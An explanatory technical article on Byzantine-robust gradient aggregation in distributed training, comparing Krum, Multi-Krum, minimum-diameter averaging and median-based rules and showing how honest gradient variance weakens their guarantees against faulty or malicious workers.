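# Distance-Based Byzantine-Robust Aggregation and Gradient Variance

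## Distributed training with workers that cannot be trusted

Training a large machine-learning model on one computer would take far too long, so engineers spread the work over many. Meta, for example, used 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs) to train its Llama 3 405B language model (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). In the simplest arrangement, one machine, the server, holds the model, and the other machines, the workers, compute suggested changes to it. The server normally averages these suggestions. Byzantine-robust aggregation is the study of what the server should do instead when some workers may send false suggestions, through malfunction or malice. The name comes from a computer science allegory about generals who must agree on a plan when some of them are unreliable.

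One family of defences, distance-based rules, compares the vectors the server receives and favours those that lie close to one another. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) introduced Krum, the first such rule with a proven guarantee. Honest workers all estimate the same gradient, so their estimates should cluster. But each worker uses its own random sample of the data, so honest estimates also differ, and the original guarantees hold only if these differences are small relative to the gradient itself. Whether a distance-based rule protects a training run therefore depends heavily on how noisy the honest estimates are, which has nothing to do with the attackers.

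### A server, n workers and one update

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. We write them as a vector x with d entries, where d may be in the billions. A loss function Q(x) measures how badly the model does, on average, over the training data. Its gradient ∇Q(x) is also a vector with d entries, one slope per parameter. It points in the direction the loss rises fastest, so a small step the opposite way lowers the loss.

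Training proceeds in rounds. In round t the server sends the current parameters xₜ to all n workers. Worker i draws some training examples at random, computes the gradient of the loss on those examples only, and returns the resulting vector Vᵢ. The server then feeds the n vectors into a function F, the aggregation rule, and updates the model:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γₜ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ)

The learning rate γₜ sets the step size. In ordinary training, F is the average (V₁ + … + Vₙ)/n. The whole procedure is called distributed stochastic gradient descent, "stochastic" because of the random draw.

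Many large data-parallel training runs have no separate server. The GPUs exchange gradients among themselves, and each ends up with the same average that a server would compute.

### Why honest gradients disagree

Estimating the gradient from randomly sampled examples saves a great deal of computation. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, a 2016 survey, illustrates why with a training set made of ten copies of a smaller one. Computing the gradient over the full set takes ten times as much work as over the smaller set and gives the same vector, while computing it on one randomly drawn example takes the same work for either set. Real data sets are rarely that repetitive, but they do contain redundancy. However, the gradient from a single example matches the full gradient only on average, and a step based on it can go in almost any direction, including one that increases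 the overall loss. Practitioners therefore usually average the gradients of a mini-batch of b randomly drawn examples.

How far off is the result? Write g for the true gradient ∇Q(x) and G for the vector that one honest worker computes. The gradient variance is the expected squared distance between them, summed over all parameters:

σ² = E‖G − g‖²

Blanchard and colleagues write this total as dσ² because their σ² is the variance per parameter. This difference in notation matters when comparing thresholds across papers.

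Averaging b examples divides the variance by b. Let s² be the variance for a single example, and let e₁, …, e_b be the errors of the b examples in a batch, each of them zero on average. The batch's error is (e₁ + … + e_b)/b. Its squared length is 1/b² times the sum of b terms ‖eⱼ‖², each with expected value s², and cross terms that multiply one example's error by another's. The cross terms average to zero because the examples are independent, so the batch's variance is σ² = b·s²/b² = s²/b. A batch four times as large therefore halves the typical distance from the true gradient. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) note in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* that if a worker draws its batch without replacement from a finite set of D examples, the variance scales with 1/b − 1/D, which is zero when the batch is the whole set.

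Gradient variance σ² has to be judged against the length of the true gradient g, so the useful figure is the variance-to-norm ratio σ²/‖g‖². At a ratio of 1, the noise is about as long as the true gradient, and at 100 it is ten times as long. The ratio for a single example is the simplest form of what McCandlish and colleagues call the gradient noise scale. For a batch of b examples, the ratio is the noise scale divided by b, so the noise and the true gradient have equal length when the batch size equals the noise scale.

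*OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured noise scales over more than 400 training runs. They reached hundreds of images for image-generating diffusion models, tens of thousands of images for ResNet image classifiers, and about a million tokens (word fragments) for GPT-style language models. If a classifier has a noise scale of 20,000 images and each worker uses a batch of 50, the ratio of noise scale to batch size is 400. An honest worker's noise is then twenty times as long as the gradient it is meant to report, since twenty is the square root of 400.

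The ratio also tends to get worse as training goes on. A one-parameter example in the 2016 survey, due to Bertsekas, shows why. Suppose each training example's loss is a parabola, and the bottoms of the parabolas are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Far to the left, every example's gradient pushes the parameter to the right. Between −1 and 1, some gradients push it right and others push it left. Near 0, where the overall loss is lowest, the true gradient approaches zero, but the examples' gradients still differ. McCandlish and colleagues saw the corresponding pattern in real training, where the noise scale rose as the loss fell.

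Gradient noise is not much of a problem in ordinary distributed training. Averaging over n honest workers divides the variance by n, just as averaging over a batch of b examples divides it by b, so the average from a hundred workers has the same variance as the gradient from one worker with a batch a hundred times larger. Noise becomes a problem when the server has to evaluate each worker's vector individually.

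### What a Byzantine worker may do

Blanchard and colleagues set out the threat model that most later work has kept. Of the n workers, up to f are Byzantine, and a Byzantine worker may send any vector. It knows the aggregation rule and the vectors the honest workers send in the same round, and it can coordinate with the other Byzantine workers. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis, 2019) describes the attackers as a single adversary with unlimited computing power, a private network and access to the full training data. The adversary cannot forge messages from honest workers or invent extra identities.

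The model assumes that honest workers send vectors drawn independently from one distribution whose mean is the true gradient. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) still assumes that honest gradients are correct on average and have bounded variance, though in practice workers may hold different data, which complicates matters. Most authors also assume a trustworthy server. El Mhamdi and colleagues drop that assumption and replicate the server on at least 3k + 1 machines, of which k may be Byzantine.

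The server never observes f, so the operator has to pick it, and a wrong guess voids the guarantee. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) states that no rule can be robust unless f is less than half of n. An adversary that controls half the workers could form a group as large and as coherent as the honest one.

These assumptions describe a deliberate worst case. The conference version of the Krum work, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), lists the more ordinary problems it represents: software bugs, network delays, biased local data, and attackers.

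Broken hardware is the best-documented reason a worker cannot be trusted. Avraham and colleagues count 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, most of them from GPU or memory faults. Operators notice crashes but may miss silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong number without an error message. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, cite six interruptions from this cause in Meta's 54 days, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini. They then trained identical models on healthy machines and on fifteen machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. The errors in individual gradients were mostly small, staying under 2% of the gradient's length on twelve of the fifteen machines and reaching about 5% at worst. Yet fine-tuning on some of the machines produced spikes in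 the loss, which in some cases ruined the model.

Faults can also produce enormous gradients. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) deliberately flipped bits inside the matrix multiplications of small language models. The gradient norm, normally about 2, jumped in some runs to between 10² and 10¹⁹. Their fault rates were far above those of real clusters, so the experiment shows how much damage one fault can do but gives little evidence of how often such faults occur.

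Bad data, such as examples with wrong labels, can also make a worker send a misleading gradient, even when it computes that gradient correctly. Critics of the threat model have long objected that arbitrary gradients are far-fetched when the workers are mostly trustworthy machines. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) respond by proving that any gradient attack can be turned into an attack through poisoned data alone. Their proof covers personalised federated learning, where each participant keeps its own data and trains its own variant of a model, under formal conditions on how well the system learns, so it does not settle whether the objection holds in a company's own data centre.

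People can also interfere with training deliberately. In October 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had fired an intern who allegedly "maliciously interfered" with the training of its models (Fortune, 2024). Some runs now admit strangers by design. Avraham and colleagues trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days on 330 machines, mostly consumer GPUs, whose owners joined and left as they pleased. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, did the same at 72 billion parameters. Their defence relies on scores rather than distances. A validator program scores each contribution, mainly by how much it lowers the loss on a small test batch, and the system rescales the accepted ones by their median length before averaging them. The rescaling stops any one contributor from dominating through size, but a contribution that passes the scoring still enters the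 average, whatever its direction.

A data centre does not need the full threat model if faulty chips are the worst it faces, since a 2% error does little harm in a single step and a vector of length 10¹⁹ is easy to spot. The full model seems about right for a run that anyone with a GPU can join, with money or reputation at stake.

### One worker is enough to control the average

Blanchard and colleagues prove the weakness of averaging in one line. Suppose the server uses any weighted sum, F = λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ, with no weight equal to zero. Let U be whatever vector the attacker would like the server to use, and let worker n be the attacker. It sends

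Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

and the sum comes out as exactly U. For the plain average, where every weight is 1/n, this means sending nU minus the sum of everyone else's vectors. With three workers and one parameter, say the honest workers send 1.0 and 1.2, and the attacker wants −1. It sends −3 − 2.2 = −5.2, and the average is −1. An attacker who repeats this every round can steer training to any model it likes, as *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (2019) also points out. Choosing cleverer weights does not help, because the construction works for all of them.

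The attacker here needs to know the other vectors, but a broken chip can corrupt the average by chance. If one worker among a thousand sends a vector of length 10¹⁹, the average has a length of about 10¹⁶, and almost all of its direction comes from the fault. Many training recipes cap the length of the gradient before each step (Altenbernd and colleagues used a cap of 1.0). Capping after averaging restores a sensible step size but leaves the bad direction in place.

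The server could give the Byzantine worker a weight of zero only if it could identify that worker. It could have several workers process the same examples and compare their answers, but Blanchard and colleagues object that the repeated computation defeats the purpose of spreading the work. The remaining option is to replace the average with a rule that is not a weighted sum. Bareilles and colleagues call this problem robust mean estimation. The server receives n vectors, f of which are arbitrary, and must estimate the mean of the honest ones without any label that identifies them.

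### Noise or sabotage

A server can use distance to tell noise from sabotage when the variance of honest gradients is small relative to their squared norm. Suppose the ratio σ²/‖g‖² is 0.01, and an attacker who has the training data computes the true gradient g and sends −g. The squared distance between two honest vectors is on average 2σ², or 0.02‖g‖², since each has its own noise. The average squared distance from the attacker's vector to an honest one is σ² + 4‖g‖², or 4.01‖g‖². This is about 200 times as large, so any sensible rule would discard the attacker's vector.

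The classifier from before has a ratio of 400, so the squared distance between two honest vectors is on average 800‖g‖². The attacker's vector, −g, has no noise, so its average squared distance from each honest vector is only 404‖g‖². A server that picks the vector nearest to the rest would therefore pick −g and take a step that increases the loss. The two distances are equal at a ratio of 4, and above that the server would select even this crude attack.

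## How distance-based rules choose among gradients

Krum is easiest to understand as a fix for a simpler rule, which defines the gradient nearest to the rest as the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. The simpler rule fails even when honest gradients contain almost no noise.

### Two colluders beat the obvious definition

Blanchard and colleagues show that this rule withstands one attacker but not two. The sum of squared distances from a point to a set of vectors grows with the point's distance from their average, so the rule always picks the received vector closest to the average. A lone attacker gains little, because a distant vector moves the average only 1/n of the way towards itself. With two attackers, one can send an extreme vector that moves the average to a point they choose, and the other can send that point.

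Suppose five honest workers estimate the gradient of a one-parameter model and send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.7. Two attackers want the server to use −1, which would move the parameter the wrong way. One sends −1 and the other sends −12, which brings the average of all seven values to −1. The server picks the value with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. That sum is 145.6 for −1 and 170.9 for 0.9, the best honest value, so the server picks −1.

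### Krum counts only near neighbours

Krum, which takes its name from a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire, leaves distant vectors out of the count. For each vector Vᵢ the server computes the squared distance to every other vector, keeps the n − f − 2 smallest, and adds them up:

s(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖², over the n − f − 2 vectors Vⱼ nearest to Vᵢ

The vector with the lowest score becomes the update. If two vectors tie, the server takes the one from the worker with the smaller identifier. With seven workers and f = 2, each score covers three neighbours. The extreme value −12 is now too far from the other values to affect any score but its own. The attackers' −1 scores 12.02, from its distances to 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, while the honest 1.1 scores 0.09 and is chosen.

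El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019), in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, explain the "minus 2" in the neighbourhood size n − f − 2. For any honest vector, there are at least n − f − 1 other honest vectors, so a neighbourhood of n − f − 2 must leave out at least one of them. Every vector in the neighbourhood is at least as close as the one left out. Byzantine vectors can therefore enter an honest vector's score, but each adds no more than the distance to some honest vector would.

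If a Byzantine vector wins, its score is no higher than any honest vector's score, and the distances between honest vectors limit those scores. So the winner must lie fairly near its own honest neighbours. Blanchard and colleagues compare this to the median of a list of numbers. If more than half the numbers are honest, the median lies between two honest numbers or equals one of them, even when a Byzantine worker sent it.

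The argument works only if the selected vector has at least one honest neighbour. At most f of its n − f − 2 neighbours can be Byzantine, which leaves at least n − 2f − 2 honest ones, so Krum requires n ≥ 2f + 3. It therefore tolerates up to 3 Byzantine workers out of 10, or 48 out of 100. With only 2f + 1 workers, each vector would have f − 1 neighbours, and f attackers that all sent the same vector would each get a score of zero, the lowest possible.

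### A selection by hand

In an example with n = 5 and f = 1, each score covers two neighbours. Four honest workers send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3. The table gives every score for two values the Byzantine worker might send.

| Vector | Score if the Byzantine worker sends 10 | Score if it sends 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (honest) | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| 1.0 (honest) | **0.02** | 0.0125 |
| 1.1 (honest) | 0.05 | 0.0325 |
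| 1.3 (honest) | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Byzantine | 154.9 | **0.005** |

When the Byzantine worker sends 10, its nearest neighbours are 1.3 and 1.1, so its score is 8.7² + 8.9² = 154.9. The value 1.0 has a neighbour 0.1 away on either side, so it has the lowest score, 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Krum therefore outputs 1.0, whereas a plain average would give 2.86.

When the Byzantine worker sends 0.95, that value is 0.05 from both 0.9 and 1.0 and has a score of 0.005, so Krum outputs it. Any false value strictly between 0.9 and 1.1 would win or tie here, so the attacker can set the update anywhere in that range. This is consistent with Krum's guarantee, which is only that the output is close to honest vectors, even if a Byzantine worker sent it. The harm a close vector can do depends on how spread out the honest vectors are, so the guarantee includes a variance condition.

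Published versions of Krum differ in how many neighbours they count, and this changes results. The original uses each vector's n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. Bareilles and colleagues use n − f − 1, because they count the vector itself among its n − f nearest. In the example, that means three neighbours instead of two, and the output moves from 1.0 to 1.1 when the attacker sends 10. With this count, their robustness proof holds whenever n > 2f. The federated-learning library Flower keeps the original n − f − 2 in its code (*Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum*). Anyone relying on a theorem should check that the software counts neighbours in the same way.

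Blanchard and colleagues have the server treat a vector that fails to arrive as a vector of zeros. The average squared distance from zero to an honest vector is σ² + ‖g‖², compared with 2σ² between two honest vectors, so a distance-based rule tends to select the zero vector whenever the variance-to-norm ratio exceeds 1. One crashed worker could then stall training, because a zero update leaves the model unchanged. The server can avoid this by leaving the absent worker out of the round.

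### Multi-Krum keeps more of the honest work

Krum's main drawback is that the server waits for n gradients but uses only one, so it loses the noise reduction that makes distributed training worthwhile. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that Krum may need up to n times as many steps as averaging when there are no attackers.

Multi-Krum computes the same scores as Krum but averages the m lowest-scoring vectors instead of selecting only the lowest. Blanchard and colleagues had proposed a slower variant, in which the server runs Krum, removes the selected vector and repeats until it has m vectors. This multiplies the computation by m. They mentioned the single-pass version but left its proof open.

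*AGGREGATHOR* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2019) and *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi and colleagues) then extended Krum's guarantee to the single-pass rule for any m up to n − f − 2. One step of the second paper's proof looks doubtful because it assumes that the mth-best vector scores no higher than any honest vector, which is certain only for the top-ranked vector. The 2026 proof by Bareilles and colleagues is safer to rely on. It takes a different approach and covers every m up to n − f, with the best bound at m = n − f.

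With 11 workers and f = 2, Multi-Krum with m = n − f − 2 keeps seven gradients. El-Mhamdi and colleagues tested this setting without an attack, training a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, for 3,000 steps. Multi-Krum came close to the accuracy of plain averaging. The coordinate-wise median, which gets roughly the benefit of one gradient per step, was visibly less accurate. Only larger batches or more steps make up for discarded gradients.

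Averaging also dilutes the false vectors that get through. In the earlier image classifier example, with a variance-to-norm ratio of 400 and four of the 20 workers sending −g, Krum outputs −g. Multi-Krum with m = 14 also accepts all four false vectors but averages them with ten honest ones, so its output is on average (10 − 4)/14, or about 0.43, times the true gradient. Training still progresses, but more slowly. An attacker can remove this protection by sending −10g instead. That vector lies at an average squared distance of 521‖g‖² from an honest vector, still well under the 800‖g‖² between two honest vectors, so the server accepts it too. Four copies turn the average output into about −2.1g.

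There is little reason to prefer Krum to Multi-Krum, since both need the same distances. Bareilles and colleagues report that practitioners clearly favour Multi-Krum, and cite several comparisons in which it was both faster and more robust.

### Minimum-diameter averaging searches whole groups

Minimum-diameter averaging (MDA) selects a group of vectors together, whereas Krum scores each vector separately. The server considers every subset of n − f vectors and measures each subset's diameter, the largest distance between any two of its members. It then averages the subset with the smallest diameter. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, state that MDA requires n ≥ 2f + 1, which is the weakest requirement any rule can have.

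Any n − f honest vectors form one of MDA's candidate subsets, so the diameter of the subset it selects is at most that of the honest group. The selected subset also has more than f members, so at least one is honest. Every false vector in the average therefore lies within one honest diameter of an honest vector. *Fast Multidimensional Approximate Agreement with Optimal Resilience Using Ball Validity* (2026) uses these bounds on the subset's diameter and membership to show how machines that exchange vectors can reach agreement. By the measure in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022), MDA's worst-case error is within a factor of two of the best that any rule can achieve.

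The price is the search. The number of subsets is the number of ways to choose f vectors out of n:

- 55 for 11 workers with f = 2
- 53,130 for 25 workers with f = 5
- about 10 billion for 50 workers with f = 10

MDA is practical for a small cluster, although Blanchard and colleagues rejected the idea because they thought it required too much computation. The server computes the distances between vectors once and then searches a table of n² numbers, so the length of the gradients does not affect the search. With a dozen workers, the search takes almost no time compared with computing the distances. MDA becomes impractical with several dozen workers, unless f is very small.

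### Rules that do not select

The geometric median is the point y that minimises the total distance to the received vectors:

‖y − V₁‖ + ‖y − V₂‖ + … + ‖y − Vₙ‖

The geometric median differs from the obvious rule in that y may be any point and the distances are not squared. Removing the squares defeats the colluders. In a sum of squares, a vector's pull grows with its distance, so −12 has great influence. Without the squares, every vector pulls equally at any distance, so the honest majority outweighs the rest as long as f is less than half of n. With a single parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median, and the seven values from the collusion example give 1.0.

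The geometric median discards no vectors, so each false vector still has a small, limited influence on the result. It has no closed formula for vectors with many entries, so the server approximates it by taking a weighted average, giving less weight to vectors far from the current estimate, and repeating until the estimate settles. Each pass takes about as much computation as a plain average.

Coordinate-wise rules do not use distances between whole vectors. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the n received values for each parameter. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean discards the f largest and f smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. Both need little computation, but they can produce an update unlike any gradient a worker sent. If three honest workers send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), and the update leaves the model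 unchanged. Bulyan, a rule designed for models with very many parameters, combines a Krum-style selection with a coordinate-wise step and requires n ≥ 4f + 3.

### What the rules return and what they cost

The next table applies each rule to the five-worker example, in which the honest values average 1.075.

| Rule | Output if the attacker sends 10 | Output if it sends 0.95 | Workers required | Server's work |
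|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.86 | 1.05 | no protection | n·d |
| Krum | 1.00 | 0.95 | 2f + 3 | n²·d |
| Multi-Krum, m = 4 | 1.075 | 0.99 | 2f + 3 | n²·d |
| MDA | 1.075 | 0.99 | 2f + 1 | n²·d plus the subset search |
| Geometric median | 1.10 | 1.00 | 2f + 1 | n·d per pass |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.10 | 1.00 | 2f + 1 | n·d |
| Trimmed mean | 1.13 | 1.02 | 2f + 1 | about n·d |

When the attacker sends 10, Multi-Krum and MDA recover the exact honest average. When it sends 0.95, both accept the false value and discard the honest 1.3 because it lies at the edge of the group. Removing honest outliers loses some accuracy, and here both rules return 0.99, which is farther from the honest average than the plain average is.

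Krum takes on the order of n²·d operations, according to *Brief Announcement* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), because the server compares every pair of vectors across all d parameters. For 100 workers and a billion parameters, that is roughly 10¹³ operations, against 10¹¹ for a plain average. Krum's disadvantage against the median is smaller than these formulas suggest, because a graphics processor computes distances very efficiently. El-Mhamdi and colleagues timed Multi-Krum against PyTorch's built-in median on a 2017 gaming card. Multi-Krum was faster with up to 17 workers at ten million parameters, but only with up to seven at 100,000 parameters.

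Damaskinos and colleagues tested Multi-Krum in a complete training system and found that, when no worker attacked, it slowed training by 19% compared with unmodified TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework.

Memory can be a tighter limit than arithmetic. A distance-based rule needs the individual gradients, and 100 gradients of a billion 4-byte numbers each take up 400 gigabytes. Training setups in which GPUs pass running sums to one another never collect these gradients in one place. But squared distances add up across parameters, so each machine can handle one slice of every gradient and share only its partial distances.

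A sound rule can still fail because of the software that runs it. A malicious worker can send vectors containing infinities or "not a number" entries to disrupt the arithmetic, so Damaskinos and colleagues made their implementation tolerate them. They also found that TensorFlow let any machine in the cluster run operations on any other, so a Byzantine worker could overwrite the model's parameters without sending a gradient. They patched TensorFlow so that the server ignored such commands.

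## How much gradient variance each rule tolerates

To prove Krum's guarantee, Blanchard and colleagues defined what counts as an acceptable output, then calculated how small the variance-to-norm ratio σ²/‖g‖² must be for Krum to produce one.

### An acceptable output

Let F be the rule's output, g the true gradient and G the vector one honest worker sends. A rule is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, for some angle α of at least 0 and less than 90 degrees, if F meets two requirements no matter what up to f Byzantine workers send:

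- **Direction:** ⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)·‖g‖² > 0
- **Moments:** for r = 2, 3 and 4, E‖F‖ʳ is at most a linear combination of products of moments of ‖G‖ whose powers add up to r.

E is the average over the random examples that the honest workers draw. The definition takes the worst case over the attackers' behaviour, not an average, as El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault stress in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018).

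The inner product ⟨E F, g⟩ is positive when the average output points less than 90 degrees away from g, and a small step of size γ lowers the loss by about γ⟨F, g⟩. The angle α comes from a ball centered at the tip of g, with a radius r smaller than ‖g‖. If the average output lies inside this ball, its angle from g is at most α, where sin α = r/‖g‖. At α = 30 degrees, the radius is half the length of g, so the component of the average output along g is at least half of ‖g‖. The inequality alone is slightly weaker than the ball condition, since it also allows a large component perpendicular to g. Krum's proof shows that the average output lies in the ball, which implies both the inequality and the bound on the angle.

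A rule could meet the direction requirement and still ruin training. Its output might be g plus an enormous vector in one round and g minus the same vector in the next, which averages to g but moves the model far from where g would take it each time. The moment requirement excludes this by tying the typical size of the output to the typical size of honest gradients. It goes up to the fourth power because the convergence proof tracks the fourth power of the model's distance from the origin, and the change in that quantity after one step includes the fourth power of the step's length.

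Newer rules still rely on this definition. *FORTA* (2025), for instance, adjusts Krum's scores using an estimate of how likely each worker is to be Byzantine, and proves its resilience under the same definition, again assuming a variance condition.

### Krum's condition

Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if n ≥ 2f + 3 and

2·K(n, f)·σ² < ‖g‖²

where

K(n, f) = n − f + [f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)] / (n − 2f − 2)

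The angle α is given by sin²α = 2Kσ²/‖g‖². With 25 workers and f = 5, the fraction in K is (90 + 475)/13 = 43.5, so K = 20 + 43.5 = 63.5. Then sin²α is below 1 only if σ²/‖g‖² is below 1/126.9, or about 0.0079, which means the noise σ in each honest gradient must be less than about 9% of ‖g‖.

At that limit, α reaches 90 degrees and the guarantee no longer ensures any progress. Keeping α at 30 degrees requires a ratio four times smaller, about 0.002. The earlier image classifier, with 20 workers and four attackers, would need a ratio below 0.011, but its ratio is 400, about 36,000 times too large.

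Papers write the constant K in several forms. *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2020) uses κ for K itself, while Guerraoui and colleagues use κ for √(2K). Someone comparing thresholds across papers can easily be off by a square or a factor of two.

### Where the constant comes from

The proof shows that Krum's average output lies within √(2K)·σ of g. It compares the selected vector with the average of its honest neighbours, of which there are at least n − 2f − 2.

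When Krum selects an honest vector, the proof bounds the expected squared distance between that vector and the average of its honest neighbours by 2σ², because two honest vectors have an average squared distance of 2σ². Any of the n − f honest workers might be the selected one, so the proof sums this bound over all of them, which gives 2(n − f)σ².

The harder case is the one where Krum selects a Byzantine vector B, which could have any value at all. The only thing known about B is that its score is no higher than the score of any honest vector V. The proof therefore bounds V's score:

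1. Up to n − f − 2 of its terms are distances to honest neighbours, with an average of 2σ² each.
2. Up to f terms are distances to Byzantine neighbours, each at most the squared distance from V to an honest vector outside its neighbourhood.
3. Which honest vector that is depends on the random draw. The proof allows for all n − f − 1 candidates and charges 2(n − f − 1)σ² for each Byzantine term.

V's score is therefore at most 2σ²·[(n − f − 2) + f(n − f − 1)] on average, and so is B's. B's score includes its squared distances to at least n − 2f − 2 honest neighbours, so dividing this bound by n − 2f − 2 bounds B's average squared distance to them. The proof then multiplies by f, because any of the f Byzantine workers might be selected. Adding the honest case gives 2Kσ².

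K grows with f mainly because its divisor, n − 2f − 2, shrinks. A selected Byzantine vector can have at most f − 1 other Byzantine vectors among its neighbours. With 25 workers and f = 5, at least 14 of its 18 neighbours are therefore honest, and it has to be reasonably close to all of them. With f = 11, it needs only two honest neighbours, and its whole score can come from its distances to those two. The proof counts one fewer honest neighbour in each case, so the divisor falls from 13 to 1. K rises from 63.5 to 1,719, of which the case where the selected vector is honest accounts for only 14.

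Blanchard and colleagues' statement that √(2K) grows at most in proportion to n is true if f stays at a fixed fraction of n below one half. If f is the largest number Krum allows, K grows roughly as n³ and √(2K) roughly as n^1.5.

### The condition is much stricter than it needs to be

The proof shows that the condition is sufficient for resilience, but not that it is necessary. The formula suggests that the condition is much stricter than it needs to be, because it tightens as honest workers are added, even though adding them should not make aggregation riskier. With f = 0 it gives K = n, so 25 workers known to be honest would need a ratio below 0.02, and 100 would need a ratio below 0.005.

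The proof also has a gap in its first step, which assumes that the average of the selected vector's honest neighbours has expected value g. But if an attacker places a vector to one side of g, the honest vectors on that side become its neighbours, and their average is shifted the same way.

A shorter argument closes the gap and removes most of the slack. An honest vector's score adds up its n − f − 2 smallest squared distances, so it cannot exceed the sum of its squared distances to any n − f − 2 other honest vectors, which averages 2(n − f − 2)σ². The winner's score is no higher, whether the winner is honest or Byzantine. Its average squared distance to its honest neighbours is thus at most 2σ²(n − f − 2)/(n − 2f − 2). Those neighbours have errors of their own, with an average squared length of at most σ²(n − f)/(n − 2f − 2). The squared length of a sum of two vectors is at most twice the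 sum of their squared lengths, so

E‖F − g‖² ≤ σ²·[6(n − f) − 8] / (n − 2f − 2)

If the right-hand side is below ‖g‖², the average output lies inside the ball and the direction requirement holds. As part of the later theory of (f, κ)-robustness, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives a constant of nearly the same form, 6(n − f)/(n − 2f), for a Krum variant that counts more neighbours.

How much further could a better proof go? An attack that Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, describe sets a limit. All f attackers send the same vector, a tiny multiple of −g. This vector is almost zero, so its squared distance to an honest vector averages about σ² + ‖g‖². Each attacker has f − 1 identical copies at distance zero, so only n − 2f − 1 honest vectors enter its score. In a model with many parameters, where squared distances usually stay close to their averages, the attackers win if

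(n − 2f − 1)(σ² + ‖g‖²) < 2(n − f − 2)σ²

which happens once σ²/‖g‖² exceeds (n − 2f − 1)/(n − 3). Krum then outputs a vector that points the wrong way.

| n | f | K | Published condition: ratio below | Shorter argument: ratio below | Krum picks the reversed vector above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 63.5 | 0.0079 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| 25 | 11 | 1,719 | 0.00029 | 0.013 | 0.09 |
| 51 | 12 | 275.6 | 0.0018 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
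| 51 | 24 | 15,603 | 0.00003 | 0.0065 | 0.04 |

The published thresholds are between 15 and 200 times stricter than they need to be, so a run that misses them by a factor of ten may still be safe. The last column gives the upper limit on the noise-to-gradient ratio, which is below 1 in every row. No proof can therefore guarantee that Krum is safe once the noise in an honest gradient is as large in norm as the gradient.

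The tolerable ratio also falls as the assumed number of attackers rises. In the table's last column, it drops about sevenfold when the number of Byzantine workers goes from 5 to 11 out of 25. An operator who sets f to the maximum to be safe therefore gets a rule that attackers can defeat at much lower noise.

### Conditions for the other rules

Guerraoui and colleagues collect the matching conditions for other rules in a paper on combining Byzantine resilience with data privacy. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, give one for the geometric median. All of them require σ² times some constant to be below ‖g‖²:

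- Minimum-diameter averaging (MDA): 8f²/(n − f)²
- Coordinate-wise median: n − f
- Geometric median: 4(n − f)³/(n − 2f)²
- Bulyan: 2K, the same as Krum, since Bulyan uses Krum for its selection

The table converts them into the largest allowed ratio. Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3, so it cannot run in two of the four settings.

| n | f | MDA, as published | MDA, any noise | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median | Bulyan |
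|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.0070 | 0.0079 |
| 25 | 11 | 0.20 | 0.014 | 0.071 | 0.00082 | not allowed |
| 51 | 12 | 1.3 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.0031 | 0.0018 |
| 51 | 24 | 0.16 | 0.0059 | 0.037 | 0.00011 | not allowed |

MDA appears to tolerate over 200 times more variance than Krum because it averages n − f vectors, at most f of which are false. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that its output differs from the honest average by at most f/(n − f) times the largest distance between a vector in the selected group and one in the honest group. That distance is at most twice the diameter of the honest group, because both vectors lie within one diameter of some honest vector that belongs to both groups. If the squared diameter equals 2σ², this bound gives exactly the published constant.

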